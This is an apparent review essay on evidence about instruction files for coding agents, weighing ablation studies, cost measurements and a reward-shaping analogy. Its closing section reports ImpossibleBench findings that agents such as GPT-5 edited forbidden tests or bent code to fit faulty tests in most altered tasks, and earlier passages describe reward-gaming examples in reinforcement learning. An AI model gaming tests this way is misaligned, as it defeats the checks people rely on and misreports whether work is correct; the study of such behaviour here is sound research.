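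Some of the variation between the runs with one rule removed may come from the rules rather than chance. Those runs solved between 16 and 28 of the 35 tasks, while repeated runs with no rules, reported elsewhere, solved 24 to 26 of the same tasks. The ban on refactoring seems the most likely to have had a real effect, but one useful prohibition would not show that prohibitions are useful in general.

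The pattern could also come from what the rules are about, since the helpful ones all tend to keep the patch small. On a benchmark of bug fixes, an unnecessary change can fail a task by breaking a test but earns no credit for tidier code, so a small patch is usually safer. Zhang and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over to work that rewards broader changes. Their list also includes almost the same rule in positive form, "Make minimal, targeted changes", and removing it lost one task. Both that rule and the ban on modifying unrelated files were still in place when they removed the ban on refactoring, which makes the loss of seven tasks harder to explain.

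An experiment on polarity would need to test the same rule in both forms. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked how agents follow the instructions in their context files and found that compliance differed sharply even between instructions of the same category. The paper recommends studying each instruction separately.

### Single rules and pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested each of the 18 rules alone, on 17 tasks that the agent normally solved without rules. Fourteen rules appeared to break at least two tasks, and three appeared to break four. But the agent also failed two of the 17 tasks when it repeated them with no rules, so two failures under a rule may not have been caused by the rule.

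If every task had a 2-in-17 chance of failing regardless of what the file contained, about 11 of the 18 rules would seem to break two or more tasks, and two or three would seem to break four or more. The actual counts are a little higher, so some rules may really break tasks, but the experiment can't show which ones. The ban on new dependencies was among the three worst-performing rules, although it had counted as helpful in the removal experiment.

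Zhang and colleagues also tested five pairs of rules. They predicted each pair's score by adding the scores of the two rules and subtracting the no-rule score. Three predictions came within ten points of the actual score. For the pair with the least accurate prediction, the agent solved 71.4 per cent of tasks with no rules, 54.3 per cent with the first rule and 65.7 per cent with the second. The predicted score with both rules was 48.6 per cent, but the agent solved 71.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second rule offset the harm done by the first. However, they ran each condition only once, so the first rule's low score may have been due to chance.

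These tests also include five no-rule scores on the 35 tasks, which average 72.0 per cent, about six points more than the agent scored with all 18 rules. Seven of the ten single-rule scores were also below the no-rule score for the same pair. Curated rules appeared to raise the pass rate by 13.8 points in the first experiment, but here, if anything, they lowered it. The experiments therefore do not show whether a file of sensible rules helps or hurts this agent overall.

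Zhang and colleagues instead say that individually harmful rules partly cancel each other out when a file combines them, which they call distortion averaging. That is possible, but it assumes that the harm measured for each rule was real and not mostly noise.

### Potential-based reward shaping

To explain the polarity pattern, Zhang and colleagues borrow a theorem from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The theory describes a task as a set of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A policy is a way of choosing an action in each state. If the program receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, it may take a very long time to learn, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

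The added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. A designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain points indefinitely by going forward and back. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which a similar problem occurred. A simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point because it was rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalised for riding away. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly without trying to score.

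Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close that state is to the goal. When the program moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the program waits for it. The theorem is that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged.

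When γ = 1, the extra rewards along a run are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the final potential minus the initial one. With discounting, the total over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes in a discounted task that never ends, as long as the potentials are bounded. For tasks that do end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy of setting the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases, every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

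In the bicycle example, suitable potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive positions. A step forward still earns the extra 3 points, but a step back now loses 3 extra points, so riding back and forth loses 2 points per round, as it did before the designer added the bonus. The program still gets some guidance along the way. Parr notes that a good potential speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but neither changes the best policy.

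### Why prohibitions don't fit the theorem

Zhang and colleagues compare positive directives to badly chosen extra rewards, which pull the agent away from its task. They compare prohibitions to reward shaping that depends on the state, since a ban on refactoring has an effect only when the agent is about to refactor. They argue that this brings prohibitions closer to valid potential-based shaping.

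But the theorem requires a difference of potentials, which is not the same as dependence on the state. The footballer's bonus depends on the state, because the robot receives it only at the ball, and it still ruins the policy. A constant bonus c on every step is potential-based even though it doesn't depend on the state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that it corresponds to a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), since multiplying that potential by γ − 1 gives c. This bonus is harmless in a task that never ends, but in one that ends it can change the best policy, because the program may earn more by delaying the end. A coding task ends, so an agent with such a bonus would have a reason to keep working after fixing the bug.

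A prohibition meant to affect the finished patch can't work as a potential-based penalty. Suppose a ban on refactoring acts like a penalty. If it is potential-based, the extra rewards over a whole run must add up to the same total for every finished patch. An agent that refactored would therefore have the penalty cancelled before the end of the run, even if its refactoring stayed in the patch. Such a ban could guide the agent's search but wouldn't change the ranking of finished patches, and a developer who forbids refactoring presumably wants patches without it to rank higher.

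The theorem doesn't imply that prohibitions are harmful either. Ng and colleagues proved that the potential-based form is necessary only in the absence of further assumptions about the task, and as Parr put it, some task will exist that "exploits" any other kind of added reward. On a particular task, a penalty for refactoring may do no harm because the best patch involves no refactoring, and a directive to follow the code style may do no harm because the best patch follows it anyway. The ban on new dependencies in the earlier toy example was a prohibition, and it did cause the distortion. Whether a rule does harm depends on whether it conflicts with the best available patch, which can't be determined from the rule's grammatical form.

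More basically, the theorem concerns rewards for a program that is learning, whereas an instruction file adds text to the prompt of a model whose training is over. The theorem also does not imply that the pass rates of two rules should add up, as Zhang and colleagues predicted for their pairs, because the share of tasks that an agent solves need not add up the way rewards do. They call shaping a "generative metaphor" and report that two of the three predictions they drew from it failed or held only in part. Shaping may be a useful source of ideas, but it gives no independent reason to believe the polarity pattern.

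### Rules that are hard to follow

Another study from April 2026 seems to support the opposite advice. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave language models programming tasks with six constraints each and checked automatically whether the code met them. Tang concludes that positive constraints "appear easier to follow" than negative ones, presumably because a negative constraint requires the model to suppress a solution it would otherwise produce.

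Tang's data better support a different distinction, between ordinary and counter-intuitive constraints. Tang had marked two constraints in each task in advance as counter-intuitive, meaning that they went against what the model would probably do by default. Models obeyed 99.8 per cent of the ordinary constraints and 90.5 per cent of the counter-intuitive ones. Of the 47 failures in the main experiment, 36 came from two tasks in which the models were supposed to style web pages with CSS Modules but kept writing the styles inline. In one of these tasks, the styling constraint was mainly a positive demand to use CSS Modules, and the models still broke it in 17 of 21 cases. They never broke the constraints that restricted dependencies.

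A follow-up experiment tested eight further constraints that ruled out common programming tools, on nine runs each. The model obeyed seven of them every time. It always broke the eighth, a ban on Python's urllib library, because it avoided the library for network requests but still used part of it to parse web addresses. Prohibitions were therefore not especially hard to follow in general, but the model had trouble with a few constraints that conflicted with strong habits. Tang never tested the same constraint in a positive and a negative form, so the effect of the wording remains unknown. *Harness-IF* (2026) labels each of its 642 rules by whether it is a requirement or another kind of instruction and, independently, by whether it goes with or against what the agent does unprompted.

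Even if prohibitions were harder to follow, they could still be more useful. Tang measured compliance but not whether the programs worked, while Zhang and colleagues measured whether the patches passed the tests. How much a rule helps depends on how far it changes the agent's behaviour and how much that change improves the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent refactors unrelated code in 40 per cent of its runs, and that doing so lowers its chance of passing by 50 percentage points. A ban that reduces refactoring to 10 per cent of runs would raise the pass rate by 15 points, even though the agent still sometimes breaks the rule. An agent might always follow a rule to use meaningful variable names, but the rule would add nothing if the agent would have used such names anyway.

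A rule can also be easy to follow and harmful. An agent can easily read the existing test files, but it may spend effort on them that it needed to fix the bug. We can't tell from the removal experiment's pass rates whether this happened, because they don't show whether the agent followed the rule.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that prohibitions will stay useful for longer. As models improve, they learn good style and sensible procedure in training, but training can't cover the limits a particular organisation has set. This is a good argument for writing down information the model would otherwise lack, but it applies equally to positive instructions, such as one naming the command that builds a project with an unusual setup.

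## Repository context files that agents follow without solving more tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran one agent on at most 58 tasks at a time, which is too few to show whether a whole instruction file helps or hurts. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, compared four agents with and without a file on 438 tasks. The agents did what the files asked, and the average task cost about a fifth more, but they solved roughly as many tasks as they did without a file. The researchers have revised the paper since it first appeared in February 2026, so some figures in early news reports no longer match the current version.

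### Two sets of tasks

Of the 438 tasks, 300 come from SWE-bench Lite, another set of bug fixes from popular Python projects. These projects have no instruction files, so the agents generated them using prompts that their vendors supply for this purpose.

The other 138 tasks form a new benchmark, CtxBench. Gloaguen and colleagues took them from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had already written an instruction file. Each task starts from a merged pull request, a proposed change that the project accepted. A coding agent wrote a description of the problem, along with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the accepted change. The researchers then inspected every task and loosened the tests in 25. One test had required an error message to contain "Can not evaluate a library", and after the edit it required only that the program fail.

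The CtxBench tests check behaviour and are designed to exclude internal details such as variable names. An agent's score therefore doesn't depend on whether it follows a project's naming conventions.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved.

| Agent and model | Lite, no file | Lite, generated file | CtxBench, no file | CtxBench, generated file | CtxBench, developers' file |
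|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

On average, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by about 2 points on CtxBench. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, or three to four tasks out of 138 (p = 0.21). The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but neither kind changed the success rate significantly compared with having no file.

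The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* covered the first version of the paper and reported a gain of about 4 points from developers' files. One of the article's headings included the phrase "worse results". The current figures support neither a gain of that size nor a clear loss.

The largest drop in the table is on CtxBench, where Claude Code solved 11 fewer tasks with a generated file. It solved 4 fewer with the developers' file. Each of these scores has a standard error of about four points, and the 11-task drop is the most extreme of twelve comparisons, so chance could easily have produced it.

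### The cost of obedience

The files had a much clearer effect on how much work the agents did. Generated files added an average of 2.45 steps per task on SWE-bench Lite and 3.92 on CtxBench, and raised the cost by 20 and 23 per cent respectively. The developers' files added 3.34 steps and raised the cost by up to 19 per cent. All of these increases are statistically significant.

A longer prompt alone could make an agent spend more, so Gloaguen and colleagues examined the traces, which are records of each agent's messages, commands and edits, to see what else had changed. Agents given a context file ran more tests, searched and read more files, and wrote more files. They also used tools more often when the file mentioned them. Agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages and runs code with them, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times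 when it didn't. For tools specific to the project, the averages were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05.

These figures compare projects whose files name a tool with projects whose files don't, so part of the gap could come from differences between the projects, since one that relies on uv is more likely to mention it. But the difference is more than a hundredfold, and in the traces agents also tested more with a file than without one on the same tasks. Agents ignoring the files is therefore a poor explanation for the flat success rates.

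A further experiment linked the cost to particular instructions. The researchers removed one kind of content at a time from the generated files and reran Codex with GPT-5.2. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the cost per task in US dollars.

| Content removed | CtxBench, solved | CtxBench, cost | Lite, solved | Lite, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.1 | 0.47 | 54.4 | 0.33 |
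| How to run the tests | 66.7 | 0.37 | 57.7 | 0.28 |
| Overview of the code | 62.3 | 0.40 | 54.2 | 0.30 |
| Setup and tools | 63.8 | 0.48 | 53.7 | 0.27 |

Removing the testing instructions cut the cost significantly, by 21 per cent on CtxBench and 16 per cent on SWE-bench Lite. Removing the content on setup and tools cut it significantly only on SWE-bench Lite. No removal changed the success rate significantly. File length had no clear relationship to cost or success, which again suggests that following the files' instructions added much more to the cost than reading them did.

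Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini issued several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already put the file in its prompt. It did this only when a file was present, so the file caused some wasted work that didn't come from following its instructions.

### Overviews that saved no time

Vendors often recommend including an overview of the code in instruction files to help agents find the relevant code sooner. Eight of the 12 developer-written files in CtxBench have one, as do nearly all the files generated by three of the four models. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before each agent first touched a file that the accepted change had modified. Neither developer-written nor generated instruction files reduced this number meaningfully, and GPT-5.1 Mini took significantly longer with an instruction file.

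The generated overviews probably repeated what the agents could read elsewhere in the project. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, generated files raised the success rate by an average of 2.7 points and did better than the developers' files. This test left out Claude Code to save money. An instruction file may therefore be more useful when a project has little documentation or when the file supplies knowledge the model lacks.

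### Why this counts as overhead

The agents did more work and solved about as many tasks, so the results show overhead but no distortion. The evidence of overhead is strongest for the testing instructions, because removing them lowered the cost without a detectable change in the number of tasks solved.

The experiment could still have missed a modest distortion. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about two points for the averages on CtxBench, so the true effect of generated files there could plausibly range from a loss of about six points to a gain of about two. In the removal experiment, GPT-5.2's solve rate on SWE-bench Lite was 3.4 points higher without the testing instructions (p = 0.099). Those instructions would be a case of distortion if the gain were real, but there is little reason to think it is, because the agent did slightly worse without them on CtxBench.

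Some of the extra work may also have value that the hidden tests don't measure, even though it didn't produce more working patches. For example, a maintainer who asks for uv may want every contributor to have the same package versions, and an agent that uses uv helps with that.

### Why more testing solved no more tasks

It may seem strange that agents could run more tests without fixing more bugs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, approached this from the other side by taking testing away. They gave three agents 200 SWE-bench tasks under several conditions. In the strictest, they left out the software that the projects depend on and added a line to the prompt: "Do not run pytest, unittest, or project test scripts." (The first two are Python tools for running tests.)

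Claude Code solved 127 of the 200 tasks under the ban and 131 with unlimited testing. Codex solved 147 under the ban and 148 with unlimited testing. The two agents ran on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two of the models that Gloaguen and colleagues used. Across both agents, the ban lowered the solve rate by 1.25 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. It cut Claude Code's token use by more than half but Codex's only a little, probably because Codex ran only about a third as many tests as Claude Code without the ban.

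The agents' own checks explain much of this. Of the patches for tasks that Claude Code and Codex failed, 81 to 100 per cent had passed the tests that the agent chose to run. A passing test gives an agent no reason to change its patch, so running more tests of the same kind only increases the cost. More than half of the tasks also needed just one edit, with or without testing.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different set of agents. In a simple harness, the model Qwen3.6-27B had one of its own tests pass in 60 per cent of its runs. It then issued 18 more commands on average, mostly for further tests and cleaning up. These commands accounted for 42 per cent of the cost of those runs, and in at least 80 per cent of those runs the model submitted the patch it already had. An instruction to test thoroughly would probably be redundant for an agent like this one.

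Banning tests may have slightly reduced the number of tasks solved. Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests anyway, so Lin and colleagues repeated one set of 100 tasks with the test commands blocked in the harness. Claude Code then solved 63 instead of 67. Only one of their six main comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of five points. The tasks were bug fixes in well-known Python projects, where a strong model can often find the fix by reading the code. Testing may help much more on less familiar code.

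### Did the files make the tasks harder?

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the extra cost also arises because the additional instructions make the task harder. Their evidence is the number of reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working out what to do. With a generated file, GPT-5.2 used 22 per cent more of them on SWE-bench Lite and 14 per cent more on CtxBench. With the developers' files, it used 20 per cent more. The increases for GPT-5.1 Mini were 10, 10 and 2 per cent respectively. Both models reason more when a task seems harder, so the researchers take the increase as a sign of difficulty.

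The Decoder reported this as a finding, but in the paper it is a hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that an agent that takes more steps reasons more often. If it runs four extra commands and thinks for the usual time before each, its total reasoning goes up even though no single decision was harder.

Dividing the reasoning tokens by the number of steps would help separate the two explanations. A better test would compare reasoning on the steps an agent must take in both conditions, such as writing the fix. If the agent reasons longer about the fix when the file contains an unrelated formatting rule, the rule has probably made the fix harder. Testing a neutral file of the same length would also show how much of the extra reasoning comes from the longer prompt. Even then, harder tasks would count as distortion only if agents failed more of them.

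### Three ways to deliver the same kind of guidance

In a smaller experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026), Khatri also found no effect on correctness and examined the failures more closely. The experiment used 17 tasks from three Python projects: the package manager pdm, a library for Google's Firebase service, and opshin, a compiler for a specialised language. The developers' context files ranged from 248 to 1,236 words. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of the tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17, three times in each condition, for a total of 288 evaluated runs.

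In the three conditions, the agents received no guidance, the whole file in the prompt, or a short hint to consult a folder of reference pages when needed. A task counted as passed only if all the hidden tests from the original pull request succeeded.

| Guidance | Claude Code, % passed | Codex, % passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Reference pages on demand | 55.6 | 52.9 |

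Claude Code's scores differ by a single run out of 45, and Codex's by at most three out of 51. For two of the projects, the reference pages contained at least ten times as many words as the instruction file, so any difference between the last two rows could come from the content or from the way the agents received it. The extra material didn't raise either agent's score, though.

The agents either always passed or always failed most of the tasks, so Khatri looked separately at four that Codex passed only some of the time. Codex passed 7 of 12 runs on these tasks without guidance and 5 of 12 under each of the other conditions. That is too few runs to show harm, but the results give no hint that the easy and impossible tasks obscured a benefit. Khatri estimates that the effect on correctness is less than 10 points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex, but warns that the experiment had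 too few tasks to establish those limits firmly and could often miss even a 30-point effect.

### Missing skill or missing knowledge

Khatri also read the near misses, runs that failed one to four hidden tests, where a context file should be most likely to help. In one Firebase task, the program needed to renew its login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a request had failed. In an opshin task, the agent built a complete optimisation with a bug in it. In another, it had worked out a rule for one version of the language from the existing code, but connected the check incorrectly for a different version. A fourth task required difficult reasoning about types. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in writing the code, and that no missing fact about the project would have helped.

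To test this, Khatri reran two of the near misses with both agents, for 36 runs in all. Codex failed all 18 of its runs. Claude Code failed every run of the opshin task. On the Firebase task, it passed two of three runs without guidance, one of three with the whole file, and none with the reference pages. The guidance never turned a task that an agent had failed into one it passed.

This is good evidence about those files, but weaker evidence about what a file could do. A developer who knew how Firebase programs should handle tokens could have written "renew the token before it expires", and the agent would probably have done so. On this view, the agent lacked knowledge that the file could have supplied but didn't. The bug in the optimisation is a better example of missing skill, since no reasonable instruction would have prevented it. Khatri made these judgements alone on a few cases, and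 accepts that a file written for a specific task might do better.

The Firebase result also looks a little like distortion, because Claude Code did worse as guidance increased. But with three runs per condition, the whole pattern depends on two runs.

### A warning about a slow test suite

One of Khatri's files, the one for opshin, did appear to save time. It warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without guidance, 2.44 times with the whole file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the reference page. With guidance, it replaced some full runs with runs of only the tests that concerned its change. The average attempt took about 45 minutes without guidance and 34 minutes with either form.

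As in the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, an instruction file changed how much the agent tested, but here the agent tested less instead of more. The opshin developers had warned about a problem that the agent could otherwise have discovered only by running into it. Their warning also includes a reason, which most rules in these files lack.

The evidence for this effect is thin. Khatri found it while looking for explanations after the main analysis and labels it exploratory. The number of full test runs fell on three of the four tasks with usable counts and rose slightly on the other (p = 0.25). Codex showed no such saving. On the Firebase project, whose tests are fast, Claude Code took slightly longer with guidance.

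Khatri calls the pattern dose-dependent, meaning that more guidance produced a bigger effect. The term is strange, because the agent with the whole file in its prompt received at least as much guidance as the agent that had to look the page up, and it ran the full suite more often. For opshin, the two forms had the same content. Agents may pay more attention to a page they have just chosen to read, but the difference could also be chance.

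### A study that found savings

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, by Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, reported in January 2026 that instruction files make agents faster, a month before the first version of *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. The team took 124 merged pull requests from ten projects and asked Codex to recreate each change, once with the developers' AGENTS.md and once without it. Codex ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming. Each change covered at most 100 lines in at most five files. A language model wrote each task description from the finished patch, because many pull requests had no usable description.

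| Measure | Median without file | Median with file | Change in median | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time, seconds | 98.6 | 70.3 | −28.6% | −20.3% |
| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% | −20.1% |
| Input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3.4% | −9.7% |

The reductions in time and output are statistically significant, but the changes in input are not. In a typical run, the agent read slightly more with a file and wrote less. Lulla and colleagues infer from the gap between the mean and the median that much of the reduction in output came from a few runs with very high output.

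They did not test whether the patches worked. They looked at 50 of the outputs to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt at the change, which rules out empty or random patches but not wrong ones. The savings could come from better guidance or from less careful work, such as skipping checks, and we can't tell which without test results.

### Reconciling the savings with the extra cost

Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with two different models, and report that the cost increase held across agents. This rules out Khatri's suggestion that the two results differ because one study used Codex and the other used Claude models. Khatri also suggests that the effects on efficiency are mechanical, because a longer prompt contains more tokens. That could explain higher costs, but not why Codex finished sooner and wrote less.

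The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. Gloaguen and colleagues measured cost and steps, whereas Lulla and colleagues emphasised running time and output. A run could take less time and still cost more if the agent read a lot and wrote little. But the choice of measure doesn't explain all of the disagreement. GPT-5.2 produced 20 per cent more reasoning tokens with the developers' files on CtxBench, and vendors normally count reasoning as output. In Lulla and colleagues' experiment, a closely related model in the same harness produced about 20 per cent less output.

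The files' contents are a more promising explanation. Lulla and colleagues kept only projects whose file covered conventions, code structure and a description of the project. They didn't require testing instructions, which caused much of the extra cost in the removal experiment. A file that mainly describes the project gives the agent less to do. Lulla and colleagues speculate that such descriptions save the agent from exploring, but the traces from CtxBench are evidence against this, since overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner.

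The tasks also differed. When a model writes a task description from the finished patch and includes acceptance criteria, the agent may have little left to investigate. But CtxBench also used generated descriptions, and small tasks alone wouldn't turn an increase in cost into a saving. If a file adds three or four steps to every task, the increase should be proportionally larger on a short task than on a long one.

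Two later experiments found hardly any effect on cost. In Khatri's runs, Codex averaged 32 tool calls under all three conditions, and its output and running time varied by less than 4 per cent. Dhuri registered a prediction about cost before testing the idempotency file, and found that Claude Code spent 3 cents (about 4 per cent) more per project with the rules file than with no file. The neutral file cost almost exactly the same as the rules file, so the rules themselves added no measurable cost for this agent.

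These results are easier to reconcile if an instruction file's effect on cost depends on what the file says. Asking for tests raises an agent's cost, and warning that the tests are slow may lower it. The one-line ban on testing reduced Claude Code's cost by far more than any file increased it. An average over many files then depends mostly on which instructions the sampled projects included.

A direct way to check this would be to rerun the 124 small tasks with two versions of the files, one with testing instructions and one without, and score every patch with hidden tests. If the savings appeared only without the testing instructions, and the patches worked equally well, the contents of the files would explain most of the disagreement. If the faster runs produced worse patches, the apparent efficiency would be distortion.

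## Instructions about tests as a stand-in for correct code

Zarzycki found that testing instructions are among the most common instructions, and they caused much of the extra cost that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. Instructions such as "write tests first" and "make the tests pass" use tests as a proxy for correct code. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value, so a passing suite shows that the code is right for those inputs, provided the expected values are right. An agent can satisfy either instruction with bad code if its tests miss behaviour that matters or if a test is wrong.

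### Test-first instructions and broken tests

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test for the new behaviour, writes code until the test passes, and then tidies the code. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave an agent this procedure as an instruction. The agent attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a plain prompt, with the test-first procedure, and with the procedure plus a map, a text file listing the tests that cover each source file. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, compressed to fit on consumer hardware.

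The regression rate is the share of previously passing tests that fail after the agent's patch.

| | Plain prompt | Test-first | Test-first with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 100 | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
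| Regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |

Alonso and colleagues call the rise from 6.08 to 9.94 per cent the "TDD Prompting Paradox". But the agent solved 31 tasks both with and without the procedure, and the number of patches that broke something was about the same. No patch in any of the three conditions both fixed its bug and broke an existing test, so the extra damage came only from failed patches.

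The regression rates also depend on very few patches. Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with severe damage. On one, the plain agent broke all 322 tests and the test-first agent broke 4. On another, the plain agent broke 4 tests and the test-first agent broke all 352. Without the five tasks, the regression rates are 1.8 per cent for the plain agent, 1.6 per cent for the test-first agent and 1.7 per cent for the agent with the map. Excluding the worst tasks after seeing the results isn't a fair comparison, but it shows that these five account for almost the whole difference. With one run per task and no significance tests, the paradox could easily be due to chance.

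### Why a procedure can do harm without the right information

Alonso and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. A test-first agent writes a test for the reported bug and edits the code until the test passes. That test covers only the bug, whereas a regression by definition happens somewhere else. A programmer working this way also reruns older tests after each change and has a good idea of which ones the change might affect. The written procedure leaves this knowledge out because programmers already have it. Without it, an agent must either run the whole suite, which may take too long, or guess which tests matter. The agent's own passing test also gives it a reason to stop.

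The map supplies the missing information, and the low regression rate in the third condition fits this explanation. But the agent with the map submitted no patch for four of the five worst tasks. Alonso and colleagues suggest that it held back when the map indicated a risk. The test-first agent had no map and submitted almost as few patches overall, so something other than the map may have caused the empty patches.

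They offer two further reasons for the damage. This model could hold only 32,000 tokens at once, so the long procedure may have displaced code it needed from the prompt. Current frontier models have far more room. The agent may also have attempted larger changes when it worked test-first, but the main evidence is that five of its patches broke every test, compared with three from the plain agent.

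In a smaller trial of the map with a different model and harness, the agent solved 8 of 25 tasks instead of 6. Alonso and colleagues also report that cutting their guide for agents from 107 lines of test-first procedure to 20 lines raised the solve rate from 12 to 50 per cent. They measured the 50 per cent on ten tasks, where a score of 12 per cent is impossible, so the 12 per cent presumably comes from a different set of tasks.

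Telling an agent to look at tests more doesn't necessarily help either. When Zhang and colleagues removed rules one at a time, a rule to read the existing test files was one of the four that appeared harmful.

### Asking for more tests or fewer

A larger experiment found that telling agents to write tests, or not to, had little effect on success. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, told two models to write at least one new test file per task and told two others not to write any. Each model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The second column shows how often the agent started or stopped writing test files as instructed.

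| Model and instruction | Tasks on which behaviour changed | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, write none | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write none | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so almost every time and wrote about 20 per cent more output, but it solved exactly as many tasks as before, gaining 27 and losing 27 others.

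The ban may have done slight harm. Kimi and DeepSeek together lost 113 tasks and gained 91, a difference that chance could produce. The interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a team that bans test files to save money could lose some working patches. The comparison is also imperfect, because the runs with the original prompt came from a public leaderboard and some used an older version of the harness.

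The contents of the test files help explain why the files mattered so little. An assertion checks a condition and fails if it is false, while a print statement only displays a value. In the original runs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 5 assertions and 20 print statements per task when it wrote test files. The other models Chen and colleagues analysed also printed more than they checked. The agents largely used test files to see what the program did, and they could still do that with short commands under the ban. An instruction to write a test file is therefore a weak proxy even for testing, since a file that only prints values satisfies it.

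This result is consistent with the one from Alonso and colleagues. Neither experiment found a significant change in the number of tasks solved, and only Alonso and colleagues counted how many tests the failed patches broke.

### Tests that contradict the specification

When an agent's tests miss a bug, the agent may lack the skill to write better ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this uncertainty by making the proxy and the objective conflict. It changes the tests of existing programming tasks so that no correct solution can pass. For example, if the specification implies that a function should return 4, the altered test requires 5. In another version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input. An agent can pass every test only by violating the specification, so the ideal pass rate is zero.

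The benchmark has 103 tasks adapted from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified. Each task comes in both versions. A language model altered the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers kept only altered tests that the original project's fix failed, which confirms that a correct patch could not pass. Agents could see the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure.

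GPT-5, a model from 2025, broke the specification on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which a single test value had been altered, although the prompt told it to stop if it found a faulty test. The rate on the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks was 2.9 per cent. The violations included editing the tests, which was forbidden, and fitting the program to the faulty value.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the prompt on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. All four versions forbade changes to the tests.

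- Version A told the agent to implement the specification and pass all the tests.
- Version B left out the demand to pass the tests.
- Version C asked the agent to point out flawed tests and gave correct code priority over passing them.
- Version D told the agent to stop and explain when it found a flawed test, and not to bend the code to fit.

GPT-5 and the older model o3 both broke the specification more than 85 per cent of the time under versions A and B. Under version D, o3's rate was 33 per cent and GPT-5's was 1 per cent, down from a high of 92 per cent. Leaving out "pass all tests" therefore did little, probably because an agent that sees failing tests and can retry after each failure already treats passing as the goal. Telling the agent what to do about a flawed test had a much larger effect.

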